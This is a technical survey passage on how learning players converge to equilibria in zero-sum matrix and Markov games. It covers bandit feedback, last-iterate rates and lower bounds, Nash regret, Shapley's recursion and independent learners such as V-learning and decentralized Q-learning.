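With the full forecast and alternating play, the last iterate is no more guaranteed to converge than the averages are. Yet Obscuro, the first program to play Fog of War chess at a superhuman level, uses this version as its equilibrium solver.

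### Strategies that cannot be averaged

Averaging a strategy stored as a table requires only a second copy of the table, but averaging a neural network's weights does not generally average its strategies, because the strategy is not a linear function of the weights. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and shows heads with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $w = 0$ it shows heads half the time, and at $w = 10$ almost always, so the average of the two strategies shows heads 75% of the time. A network with the average weight, $w = 5$, shows heads 99.3% of the time.

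A player could store all its past networks and pick one at random before each game, which reproduces the average strategy exactly. But the storage grows with training, and the strength of the average depends on every network in the collection, including the weak ones. Playing the average in every round doesn't help, since it requires the same average. With networks, developers usually keep the current strategy, so a rule that converges only on average may leave them with a bad one.

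Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng give a further reason to study the last iterate. In generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, the payoff is neither convex nor concave in the weights. The standard guarantees for averages therefore do not apply, but the last iterate often performs well. Their theorem does not cover such payoffs either, and neither do the other rates for matrix games, which assume payoffs linear in each player's strategy. Still, extragradient and optimistic steps have improved the training of these networks in experiments.

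## How much slower is learning when players see only the payoffs they receive?

The rates so far assume full information. With bandit feedback, each player sees only a noisy payoff for the action it took. The players' average strategies still approach equilibrium at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, but the strategies they actually use approach it much more slowly unless each player can also see the other's actions.

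### Estimating payoffs nobody saw

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the row player takes action $i$ with probability $x_t(i)$ and receives $r_t$. The standard way to fill in the missing payoffs is to divide by the probability of the action taken:

$$\hat g_t(i) = \begin{cases} r_t / x_t(i) & \text{if the player took action } i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This estimate is right on average. If an action's payoff is always 0.6 and the player takes it 1% of the time, the estimate is 60 in one round out of a hundred and 0 in the others, which averages 0.6.

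The estimate is noisy. Its average square is 36 in this example and grows in proportion to $1/x_t(i)$ as the player uses the action less. At probability zero, the player learns nothing about the action, so it can't discover that a change in the opponent's play has made the action good. The player therefore has to keep some probability on every action that might still turn out best.

One common version of the estimate produces this exploration automatically. It assigns $1 - (1 - r_t)/x_t(i)$ to the action taken and 1, the highest possible payoff, to every other action. A neglected action's total estimated payoff therefore rises relative to the others until the player tries it again.

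Exp3 is multiplicative weights with estimated payoffs. In its regret bound, the term for overreaction now depends on the squared estimates, each weighted by the action's probability. An action with probability $x$ contributes at most about $x \cdot 1/x = 1$, so $d$ actions contribute at most $d$ per round. The player's expected regret is then at most

$$\frac{\ln d}{\eta} + \frac{\eta d T}{2} = \sqrt{2 d T \ln d}$$

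at the best learning rate. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds this is 679, compared with 107 under full information. As before, dividing the sum of the two regrets by $T$ bounds the duality gap of the average strategies, here the expected ones. A guaranteed gap of 0.01 takes about 1.8 million rounds, or 40 times as many as under full information.

No learning rule can beat a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ in every game under bandit feedback. Optimistic updates lose their advantage because a single noisy payoff is a poor forecast of the next round's payoffs, even when the opponent's strategy changes slowly.

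### Games in which self-play beats the square root

The worst case need not be typical. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, studied two players who both use Tsallis-INF, a rule that Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin developed for ordinary bandits. If $\hat S_t(i)$ is the total estimated payoff of action $i$, the player chooses the strategy that maximises

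$$\sum_i x(i)\, \hat S_t(i) + 4\sqrt{t} \sum_i \sqrt{x(i)} .$$

The second sum rewards spreading probability over many actions. Against any opponent, a player with $m$ actions has regret of order at most $\sqrt{mT}$. If both players use the rule, each player's regret is at most of order

$$c_1 \log T + \sqrt{c_2 T} ,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the game.

The constant $c_2$ measures how much the players must mix. In one version of the bound, it is the total number of actions the two players use in equilibrium, minus 2. If each player has 100 actions and uses three of them, $c_2$ is 4, so the coefficient of $\sqrt{T}$ falls from 10 to 2.

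The constant $c_1$ measures how hard it is to recognise the actions that the equilibrium does not use. Let $\Delta(i)$ be the amount by which action $i$'s expected payoff against the opponent's equilibrium strategy falls short of the value of the game. Then $c_1$ is the sum of $1/\Delta(i)$ over both players' unused actions. If all 194 unused actions in the example fall short by 0.1, $c_1$ is 1,940, and the logarithmic term can dominate for a long time.

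When the game has a unique equilibrium and it is pure, $c_2$ is zero and regret grows only logarithmically. The proof plays two inequalities against each other. The regret of Tsallis-INF is at most a constant $C$ times the sum of $\sqrt{x_t(i)/t}$ over all rounds and all actions outside the equilibrium. But the two players' regrets also add up to at least the sum of $\Delta(i)\, x_t(i)$, because each departure from equilibrium costs the player that much against an equilibrium opponent. Twice the upper bound minus the lower bound is still an upper bound, so in round $t$ each action contributes at most

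$$\max_{x} \left( 2C\sqrt{\frac{x}{t}} - \Delta(i)\, x \right) = \frac{C^2}{\Delta(i)\, t} .$$

The logarithm comes from summing $1/t$ over the rounds. Ito and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with reasonable regret in all games can improve on this logarithmic order, even if one learner controls both players.

An equilibrium that is nearly pure also helps. Take the game

| | Left | Right |
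|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 3ε |
| **Bottom** | 1 − ε | 2ε |

with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. In equilibrium the row player plays top 97% of the time and the column player plays right 99% of the time. Both players use both actions, so counting actions gives no improvement, but another version of the bound has a small coefficient when most of the probability is on one action. If $\varepsilon$ is about $T^{-1/3}$, regret is of order $T^{1/3}$ up to logarithms, and simulations with 512 runs at each length agreed with this rate. In matching pennies, where both players must mix evenly, the bound stays at $\sqrt{T}$.

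### The cost of good play in every round

If players' current strategies must converge, they can't explore by playing bad strategies in a few rounds, as low-regret players can. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gave the first rate for this kind of convergence when uncoupled players see only their own payoffs.

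Their rule resembles Exp3 but adds $-\epsilon_t \ln x_t(i)$ to the estimated payoff of each action, which favours actions that the player seldom uses. The bonus changes the game slightly, giving it a single equilibrium that attracts the players' strategies. As $\epsilon_t$ shrinks, the changed game approaches the original and its equilibrium moves. The players have to track this equilibrium with noisy estimates, so the bonus can't shrink quickly. The duality gap is of order $t^{-1/8}$ with high probability and $t^{-1/6}$ in expectation. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* improved the high-probability rate to $t^{-1/5}$ by having players use their running averages, as in the full-information scheme described earlier, and adding a procedure for estimating payoffs.

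Fiegel and colleagues proved in *The Harder Path* that uncoupled players can't do better than $t^{-1/4}$. Their proof uses pairs of games that differ only in the sign of a small number $\varepsilon$. Each entry is the row player's chance of winning 1:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| **Bottom** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In both games the column player's equilibrium strategy is the even mix. The row player should play top 51.5% of the time if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 48.5% if $\varepsilon = -0.01$. If the row player doesn't know which game it is in, an opponent can hold its expected payoff about $|\varepsilon|/2$ below the value in at least one of them.

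1. Suppose the column player plays left with probability $1/2 + \delta$. Top then earns $1/2 + \delta/3 - 2\delta\varepsilon$ and bottom earns $1/2 - \delta/3$.
2. Only the term $2\delta\varepsilon$ reveals the sign of $\varepsilon$. To detect a difference of this size in noisy payoffs, the row player needs of order $1/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ rounds. Against an exact even mix, it never learns the sign.
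3. A column player that always plays left has $\delta = 1/2$, and the row player needs about 40,000 rounds when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. This corresponds to the usual $t^{-1/2}$ rate.
4. But the column player's current strategy also has to be good, and the duality gap is at least about $|\delta|/3$. If $\delta$ shrinks to 0.01, the row player needs about $10^8$ rounds.

When $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both of order $t^{-a}$, the row player can learn the sign only if $t \cdot t^{-4a}$ is at least a constant, so $a$ can't exceed 1/4.

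The limit is $t^{-1/3}$ if the guarantee only has to hold in expectation. The players can then play well in most rounds and explore freely in a small fraction $p$ of them, which adds about $p$ to the expected gap. The row player can learn the sign once $t p \varepsilon^2$ is large enough, so setting $p = \varepsilon$ gives $t^{-1/3}$. Fiegel and colleagues' method achieves this rate, but the players must share a random number at the start so that they explore in the same rounds.

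*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) achieves a convergence rate of $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms, without shared randomness. Each player adds a bonus $\tau_t / x_t(i)$ to the estimated payoff of action $i$, where $x_t(i)$ is the probability of playing $i$. The bonus comes from a penalty called the log-barrier, $-\sum_i \ln x(i)$, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero.

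The log-barrier keeps a single rare sample from changing a player's strategy too much. Suppose a player takes an action that has probability $x = 0.001$ and receives a payoff of $r = 1$, so that the estimated payoff is $r/x = 1{,}000$. We can compare the squared size of the resulting step under two rules, using the units natural to each rule. Under the entropy penalty of multiplicative weights, it is $x \cdot (r/x)^2 = r^2/x$, or 1,000. Under the log-barrier, it is $x^2 \cdot (r/x)^2 = r^2$, which never exceeds 1.

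The rate depends on how quickly the players correct their error and how much noise adds to it. The bonus shrinks as $t^{-1/4}$ and the learning rate as $t^{-3/4}$, again up to logarithms. Their product, about $1/t$, is the fraction of the squared error that the players remove in round $t$, while noise adds the square of the learning rate, or $t^{-3/2}$. The amounts removed and added balance when the squared error is of order $t^{-1/2}$, so the error is of order $t^{-1/4}$, like the bonus.

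With high probability, the guarantee holds in all rounds at once, and the players don't need to know how long they will play. Fiegel and colleagues did not compute the constants, which they expect to be large in theory but reasonable in practice.

The table converts the rates into rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| What converges | Rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average strategies, with Exp3 or Tsallis-INF | $t^{-1/2}$ | $10^4$ |
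| Current strategies in expectation, with a shared random number | $t^{-1/3}$ | $10^6$ |
| Current strategies, log-barrier method of Fiegel and colleagues | $t^{-1/4}$ | $10^8$ |
| Current strategies, playing running averages | $t^{-1/5}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Current strategies in expectation, Cai and colleagues | $t^{-1/6}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Current strategies, Cai and colleagues | $t^{-1/8}$ | $10^{16}$ |

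The constants can be large. Exp3's bound for ten actions required 1.8 million rounds, not the $10^4$ that $t^{-1/2}$ alone would give. The rates are more reliable for estimating how many more rounds it takes to shrink the gap further. Making the gap ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds at $t^{-1/2}$, 10,000 times as many at $t^{-1/4}$ and 100 million times as many at $t^{-1/8}$.

### What changes when players see each other's actions

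In the lower-bound games, the effects of $\varepsilon$ against left and right cancel when the column player mixes evenly. But a row player that sees the column player's actions can keep a separate average for each column. With $\varepsilon = \pm 0.01$, top wins against left either 65.7% or 67.7% of the time, and the row player can tell which after tens of thousands of rounds, even if the column player always mixes evenly.

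The players still have to explore, however, and obvious ways of doing so are too slow or fail. If each player mixes its best current strategy with some uniformly random play, the proven rate is only $t^{-1/4}$. Bandit algorithms often do better by dropping actions that are clearly bad, but this can go wrong in a game. Hait and colleagues give an example with three actions, which from the row player's side is

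| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | ε |
| **C** | 0 | −ε | 0 |

Action B looks bad because it loses heavily to A. But it is the only action that beats C, so the players can measure C's weakness only by playing B against C. If they drop B early, they never learn $\varepsilon$. This can't happen in a bandit problem, where playing an action is enough to measure its quality.

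Hait and colleagues' method keeps every action in use and divides play into epochs, each twice as long as the last. At the start of an epoch, each player estimates the payoff matrix from the previous epoch's results, adds a log-barrier penalty for both players and computes the equilibrium of the penalised game. Each player then uses its part of that equilibrium until the epoch ends, so the players change strategy only about 20 times in a million rounds.

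The proof needs two properties. First, the less a player uses an action, the worse that action must be in the estimated game, which compensates for the larger error in its estimated payoffs. Second, no action's probability grows by more than a factor of $16d$ from one epoch to the next, so data from the last epoch remain informative about the actions that matter in the new one. The gap in every round $t$ is then of order $d^2/\sqrt{t}$ with high probability, up to logarithmic factors.

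Seeing the opponent's actions therefore cuts the rounds needed for a gap of 0.01 from $10^8$ to $10^4$, ignoring constants. But the proven constants are large. With ten actions per player, the part of the theorem's bound that accounts for the penalty takes about $10^{14}$ rounds to fall to 0.01. The best lower bound grows as $\sqrt{d}$, and Hait and colleagues suspect that the $d^2$ in the upper bound is too pessimistic. In simulations of two security games, with up to 61 actions for a player and $10^7$ rounds, their method had a smaller gap than five alternatives, including the log-barrier method for players who don't see their opponent's actions.

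Each player computes its own strategy without communication or shared randomness, so the method is uncoupled rather than coordinated self-play. It does not meet Fiegel and colleagues' stricter definition of uncoupled, under which players cannot observe their opponent's actions. The players are not independent learners either, because each one models the whole game. They see the same actions and payoffs, so they build the same matrix and compute the same equilibrium.

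Earlier upper-confidence methods achieved a cumulative duality gap of order $\sqrt{T}$ when actions are visible, but they occasionally play bad actions to explore, so their current strategies need not converge.

### Playing against an arbitrary opponent

The fast rates above assume that both players follow the prescribed rule. Against an arbitrary opponent, external regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is unavoidable in some two-by-two games even if the player knows the matrix, because the player can't predict the opponent's moves. A player that knows the matrix can avoid Nash regret, however, by playing its equilibrium strategy. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, asked how much Nash regret a player must incur while learning the matrix.

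They found that common methods lose of order $\sqrt{T}$ even in easy two-by-two games. Consider this one, which has value 1/2:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 |

If the column player mixes evenly, both rows earn 1/2, and multiplicative weights plays each half the time on average. The column player can then shift towards left by $1/(100\sqrt{T})$. The shift is too small for the row player to detect in $T$ rounds, but a row player that mixes evenly loses $\sqrt{T}/400$ in total. The equilibrium strategy, which plays top two thirds of the time, would have lost nothing. Multiplicative weights does not find this strategy because it uses only what each row has earned, not which column produced the payoff.

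A player who estimates the matrix and plays the equilibrium of that estimate also loses on the order of $\sqrt{T}$, even if they see a noisy copy of the whole matrix every round. This happens because the opponent can keep exploiting the remaining error. An upper-confidence method for matrix games fails in a similar way.

Maiti and colleagues' algorithm first identifies which actions the equilibrium uses. It then stays close to the estimated equilibrium and takes small steps towards the rows that do well against the columns the opponent plays. If the opponent exploits an error in the estimate, these steps move the player towards the true equilibrium; otherwise, the player earns at least the value of the game. Nash regret is of order $(\log T)^2$, with a constant that depends on the game and can grow exponentially with the number of actions in the equilibrium.

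This result requires the player to see both the opponent's action and a noisy copy of the whole matrix in every round. Maiti and colleagues proved a similar bound for two-by-two games when the player sees only the entry for the two actions taken. Zhang has since pursued polylogarithmic Nash regret in matrix games under the same bandit feedback.

A player that doesn't see the opponent's actions can aim for less than the value of the game, such as the best payoff that a single fixed action guarantees. For the penalty kicker, this is 5 goals in ten attempts, while the value of the game is 7.17. In *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026) compare the player's earnings with this lower target. They prove that Tsallis-INF, an algorithm that uses only the player's own payoffs, does well by this measure against any opponent.

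If the game has no pure equilibrium, the total shortfall stays below a constant, because regret is at most of order $\sqrt{mT}$ while the target lies below the value by a fixed amount every round. The player therefore eventually gets ahead of the target and stays there. For the penalty kicker, the bound shows that this happens after roughly 1,000 kicks. The same argument works for any rule with regret of order $\sqrt{mT}$, but the player can still fall short of the value itself by an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$.

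The result is stronger when the game has a strict pure equilibrium, because the target then equals the value. Let $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_c$ be the smallest amounts that the row and column players lose by switching to another action while the opponent stays at the equilibrium. With a fixed number of actions, Nash regret is at most of order $\log T / (\Delta_r \Delta_c)$ against any opponent. In self-play, it is at most of order $(1/\Delta_r + 1/\Delta_c) \log T$. If both amounts are 0.01, the factor multiplying $\log T$ is 10,000 against any opponent and 200 in self-play.

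Ito and colleagues proved that a player who can't see the opponent's actions can't avoid a total loss of order $1/(\Delta_r \Delta_c)$. The opponent can occasionally play a different column, just often enough to make the player's two rows earn almost the same, with a difference of order $\Delta_r \Delta_c$. The player needs about $1/(\Delta_r \Delta_c)^2$ rounds to detect this difference. Until then, it chooses the worse row part of the time and loses an amount of order $\Delta_r \Delta_c$ per round. If the pure equilibrium is not strict, the total loss can be of order $\sqrt{T}$.

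## Can independent learners find an equilibrium in a game with many states?

In chess, every move changes the position the players face next. A Markov game represents such positions as states. In each round, both players see the current state $s$ and choose actions $a$ and $b$ at the same time. The row player receives $r(s,a,b)$, the column player receives $-r(s,a,b)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$. A player's strategy, called a policy, gives the probability of each action in every state.

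### Shapley's recursion

Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953 and showed how to solve them by working backwards. Suppose play lasts $H$ steps. In the last step only the immediate payoffs matter, so each state is an ordinary matrix game with a value. One step earlier, each pair of actions is worth its payoff plus the expected value of the state it leads to, and these numbers form another matrix game. In general,

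$$V_h(s) = \mathrm{val}\Big[\, r(s,a,b) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V_{h+1}(s') \Big] ,$$

where $\mathrm{val}$ is the value of the matrix with one entry for each pair $(a,b)$, and $V_{H+1} = 0$.

Take a two-step game with coins. At the start, the row player wins 1 if both players show heads and nothing if the coins differ. If both show tails, play moves to a bonus state, where the row player wins 4 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. The bonus state has value 2, because both players mix evenly there. The starting state is therefore this matrix game:

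| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | 0 |
| **Tails** | 0 | 2 |

Its value is 2/3, and in equilibrium each player shows heads two thirds of the time.

When play has no fixed end, a payoff $k$ rounds ahead usually counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Shapley's method starts from any guess at the values and applies the recursion repeatedly. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) explains that this works because changing every entry of a matrix by at most $c$ changes its value by at most $c$. With discounting, each pass therefore multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 22 passes make the error at least ten times smaller.

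This calculation needs the payoffs and transition probabilities. Players who don't know them must learn the values of later states while their opponent is still learning to play there. Suppose the column player in the example always shows heads in the bonus state. The row player soon earns 4 there, so the 2 in the starting matrix becomes a 4, and the equilibrium of that matrix moves from two thirds heads to four fifths. If the column player then learns to mix, the equilibrium moves back, even though nothing about the starting state has changed.

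Averages are also less useful than in matrix games, because payoffs are no longer linear in a player's policy. Suppose a player wins 1 only if they show heads in both of two successive states. Always showing heads earns 1, and always showing tails earns 0. Picking one of these policies at random before each game earns 1/2 on average. Averaging their probabilities in each state instead means showing heads half the time in each, which earns 1/4 on average.

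### What a coordinated learner can achieve

Coordinated self-play, in which one learner controls both players, is a benchmark for independent learners. In the usual setting, each episode starts in the same state and lasts $H$ steps, with payoffs between 0 and 1 at each step. There are $S$ states, and the players have $m$ and $n$ actions. The learner must find policies with a duality gap of at most $\varepsilon$.

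Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first such guarantee that didn't assume every state was easy to reach. Their method applies upper-confidence exploration to Shapley's recursion:

1. The learner estimates the transition probabilities from past episodes.
2. It works backwards through the steps and computes two matrices for each state, one with an upper and one with a lower estimate of every entry. The two are far apart for action pairs that it has seldom tried.
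3. It chooses how both players will act in each state, with the row player relying on the upper matrix and the column player on the lower one.
4. It plays an episode and updates its estimates.

The third step is difficult because the two players' matrices differ, so the game is not zero-sum, and no efficient way to find a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is known. Later methods instead compute a coarse correlated equilibrium, which requires only linear programming. The players' actions are then correlated, so a single learner has to choose both.

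Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, added a second bonus, proportional to the expected distance between the upper and lower values in the next step. The ordinary bonus can then be smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{S}$, which removes a factor of $S$ from the number of episodes needed. Their method, Nash-VI, needs of order $H^3 S m n / \varepsilon^2$ episodes when $\varepsilon$ is small. Any method needs at least order $H^3 S (m+n)/\varepsilon^2$.

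The product $mn$ appears because these methods keep a separate estimate for every pair of actions. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, reduced this to $m+n$ with an algorithm called V-learning. Each player keeps one value estimate and runs a separate bandit algorithm for each state and step. The player treats the payoff plus its estimate of the next state's value as the reward for its action. The regret bound of a bandit algorithm such as Exp3 depends on the player's own number of actions but not the opponent's, so one player's errors grow with $m$ and the other's with $n$.

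The values that feed these bandits improve over time, so V-learning gives recent visits more weight. After $t$ visits to a state, the latest one has weight $(H+1)/(H+t)$. With $H = 10$ and 1,000 visits, that weight is 1.1%, compared with 0.1% in a plain average.

The table compares the methods, ignoring constants and logarithms. The example has ten steps, ten states and 100 actions per player, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

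| Method | Episodes needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and Jin's method | $H^4 S^2 mn/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Nash-VI | $H^3 S mn/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{10}$ |
| V-learning | $H^6 S(m+n)/\varepsilon^2$ | $2 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Lower bound | $H^3 S(m+n)/\varepsilon^2$ | $2 \times 10^8$ |

V-learning scales better than Nash-VI with the number of actions, but it needs more episodes here because its bound grows as $H^6$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. With ten steps per episode, its bound is better than Nash-VI's only if the players have more than 2,000 actions each.

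Another advantage of V-learning is that the players do not need a shared controller. Each can run its half of the algorithm alone, using only the states, its own actions and its payoffs. Jin, Liu and Wang (2021), in *V-Learning*, extended this into a general method for converting any suitable bandit algorithm into a learner for Markov games. Independent learners can therefore find an equilibrium in a reasonable number of episodes.

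However, the equilibrium policy is unwieldy because a player has to store its whole learning history to play it. The player first picks a past episode at random. It then draws an earlier visit to the current state, with recent visits more likely, and acts as it did in that episode. In the next state, it draws again from visits before the episode it has just drawn. Liu and colleagues also point out that the policies a player uses while learning can be arbitrarily poor.

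### How plain independent learners fail

Q-learning, a standard method for a single agent in a fixed environment, is a simpler independent learner. The player keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each state, including future payoffs. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally explores.

This rule can't produce a mixed equilibrium. Suppose both players of matching pennies follow it but choose at random 10% of the time. Each shows one side of its coin 95% of the time, so the duality gap of the strategies they play is 1.8 in every round, whichever sides they favour. A player's estimates for the actions it rarely takes also become outdated as the opponent changes. No theorem guarantees that the two players' estimates approach an equilibrium, even in a zero-sum game.

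Policy gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly, in the direction that raises the player's own payoff. In a game with one state, these are the gradient steps that spiral outwards. The players' average strategies still converge to an equilibrium in matrix games, but only because payoffs there are linear in each player's strategy.

If both players repeatedly switch to best responses, play can cycle without approaching an equilibrium, even if they know exactly what each action is worth against the opponent's current policy. Anne Condon proved this in 1990 for games in which only one player acts in each state, as Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) note in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*. In these games, play does converge if one player best-responds while the other improves its policy step by step.

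### Making one player slower

Daskalakis and colleagues turned Condon's positive result into a learning rule. Both players use policy gradients estimated from their own sampled payoffs, but one has a much smaller learning rate. The slow player changes so little that the fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player effectively improves its worst-case payoff.

The proof needs to show that gradient steps do not get stuck at a poor policy, which could happen in principle because a player's payoff is not a concave function of its policy. In these games, a policy that no small change improves is nearly optimal against a fixed opponent, provided the starting distribution gives enough probability to the states that matter.

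For a target error of $\varepsilon$, the fast player's learning rate is proportional to $\varepsilon^{6}$ and the slow player's to $\varepsilon^{10.5}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and equal constants, the fast player's rate is about 32,000 times the slow player's. The number of episodes is polynomial in the size of the game and in $1/\varepsilon$, but Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to make it small.

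The guarantee also covers only the slow player, whose policies are within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on average over the episodes. To get the same guarantee for the fast player, the players must run the procedure again with the roles reversed. They also have to agree beforehand who will be slow, so their learning isn't quite independent.

Could equal learning rates work with the extragradient method, which damps the rotation in matrix games? In experiments on small random games it converged, but the standard proof fails even with a single state. Suppose that after each round the game stops with a probability that depends on the players' actions. If $R$ holds the payoffs and $Z$ the stopping probabilities, the row player's expected total is

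$$\frac{x^\top R y}{x^\top Z y} .$$

The usual convergence proofs require that the players' combined gradient step never point away from the equilibrium, and the division breaks this condition. Daskalakis and colleagues left open whether extragradient steps converge in these one-state games.

### Making values slower than strategies

In the other two-speed method, both players update their strategies quickly and their estimates of the states' values slowly. Because the value estimates barely change, each state is almost a fixed matrix game, and the players' strategies have time to approach equilibrium. The slow value updates then approximate Shapley's recursion.

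Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, built a version of Q-learning on this idea. A player needs to see only the state, its own action and its own payoff. It may not even know that it has an opponent. The rule changes ordinary Q-learning in three ways:

- The player chooses among actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimates. A temperature $\tau$ sets how evenly it mixes.
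- It divides each update by the probability of the action taken. If the step size is 0.01 and the player takes an action 5% of the time, each update to that action uses a step of 0.2. On average, all estimates then change at the same speed, and rare actions do not go stale.
- It updates the value of a state with smaller steps. After $c$ visits, for example, the steps could be $c^{-0.6}$ for the actions and $c^{-1}$ for the value. The action steps are then 40 times larger after 10,000 visits and 250 times larger after a million.

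Each player forms its own estimate of what the later states are worth, and if the two disagree, the matrix games they think they are playing may not be zero-sum. Fictitious play can cycle forever in games that aren't zero-sum. In the proof, as Ozdaglar and colleagues explain, the value estimates change slowly enough that the players' disagreement in each state eventually becomes smaller than the disagreement about later states that caused it. The disagreement therefore shrinks to zero. Each player's value estimate then tracks the value of the matrix game, and Shapley's contraction applies.

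If the players keep visiting every state, the values converge to within a multiple of the temperature $\tau$ of the true ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten actions per player, the bound is about $970\tau$, so at a temperature of 0.001 the error is at most about 1 when values range from 0 to 10. If the temperature also falls to zero at a suitable rate, the error vanishes. The theorem covers the values and a weighted average of the strategies, but it gives no convergence rate.

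### Rates for the strategies in use

*Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gave the first convergence rate for the players' current policies when both use the same rule and neither sees the other's actions. Each player takes optimistic gradient steps in every state and slowly learns the states' values. When payoffs are sampled, the players must hold their policies fixed for many rounds while they estimate each action's value, so they have to synchronise in advance.

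Cai and colleagues removed the need for the players to synchronise. They extended their rule for matrix games, which adds a bonus for seldom-used actions, to Markov games. The convergence rate is $t^{-1/8}$ in matrix games and slightly slower than $t^{-1/9}$ in Markov games.

Both results rely on the strong assumption that, whatever policies the players use, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some number $L$. Chess violates this even if a new game starts after each one ends, because a player who never opens with the king's pawn will never see the positions that follow. Without the assumption, Cai and colleagues proved a rate of $t^{-1/10}$ for a weaker kind of convergence that concerns only the states along the path of play.

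*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) kept the assumption and improved the rate to $t^{-1/4}$. A Markov game with one state is a matrix game, where uncoupled players can't converge faster than $t^{-1/4}$, so this exponent is the best possible. Earlier methods combined the tasks of averaging out the noise in a state's value and keeping that value steady enough for the policies to adjust to it, and Zhang's method separates them.

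1. The players hold their working values fixed until they have visited every state at least once. Even a rarely visited state then gets a policy update before its matrix game changes.
2. At each visit, the player updates its policy there with a log-barrier penalty of strength $\tau$, and updates a separate running average of payoff plus next value.
3. Once every state has had a visit, the working values move a small, capped distance towards the running averages.
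4. The penalty then shrinks a little, and more slowly if the working values are far from the averages.

Up to constants, the step sizes are $\tau^2$ for the running averages, $\tau^3$ for the policies and $\tau^4$ for the working values. The penalty shrinks by a fraction of order $\tau^4$ each time the players complete a tour of the states, so reaching a penalty of $\tau$ takes about $\tau^{-4}$ tours. The duality gap is proportional to $\tau$, so after $n$ tours it is about $n^{-1/4}$, up to constants.

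| Method | Which policies the guarantee covers | Gap after $t$ rounds | Extra rounds for a gap ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | The last one in a planned run | $t^{-1/8}$ | 100 million times as many |
| Cai and colleagues | Every round | slightly slower than $t^{-1/9}$ | over a billion times as many |
| Zhang | Every round | $t^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times as many |

The bound in Zhang's theorem is still far from practical. With ten actions per player, $L = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is about $11{,}000\, t^{-1/4}$, ignoring constant factors and logarithms, so it takes about $10^{16}$ rounds to fall to 1, a tenth of the largest possible payoff.

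Zhang's players also know more than Sayin and colleagues' do. Each needs to know that the game is zero-sum and how many actions the opponent has. With this knowledge and the same starting values, the two players compute identical value estimates throughout without communicating.

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) shows that without the zero-sum structure, independent learners can't closely approximate even a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, under a standard assumption about computational hardness. With $H$ steps and exact feedback, the paper's algorithm has an error of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$ after $T$ episodes. At that rate, with ten steps, making the error ten times smaller takes about 20 billion times as many episodes.

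### Regularised Markov games

Several of these methods change the game slightly. In an entropy-regularised Markov game, each player earns a bonus in every state for spreading its probability over several actions. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) studies such games when the players have full information. A similar method penalises each player for the KL divergence between its policy and a fixed reference policy. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) applies this penalty to learning from a fixed set of recorded games.

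Regularisation can also reduce regret. *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak et al., 2026) proves that a coordinated learner's regret can grow logarithmically with the number of rounds $T$, whereas the best worst-case rate without regularisation is $\sqrt{T}$. In a matrix game, this is because the penalty makes each player's payoff curve downwards around its best reply, so a small error in the strategy lowers the payoff only in proportion to the square of the error. After $t$ rounds the estimated payoffs are off by about $1/\sqrt{t}$, so the player loses about $1/t$ in that round, and these losses add up to about $\log T$.

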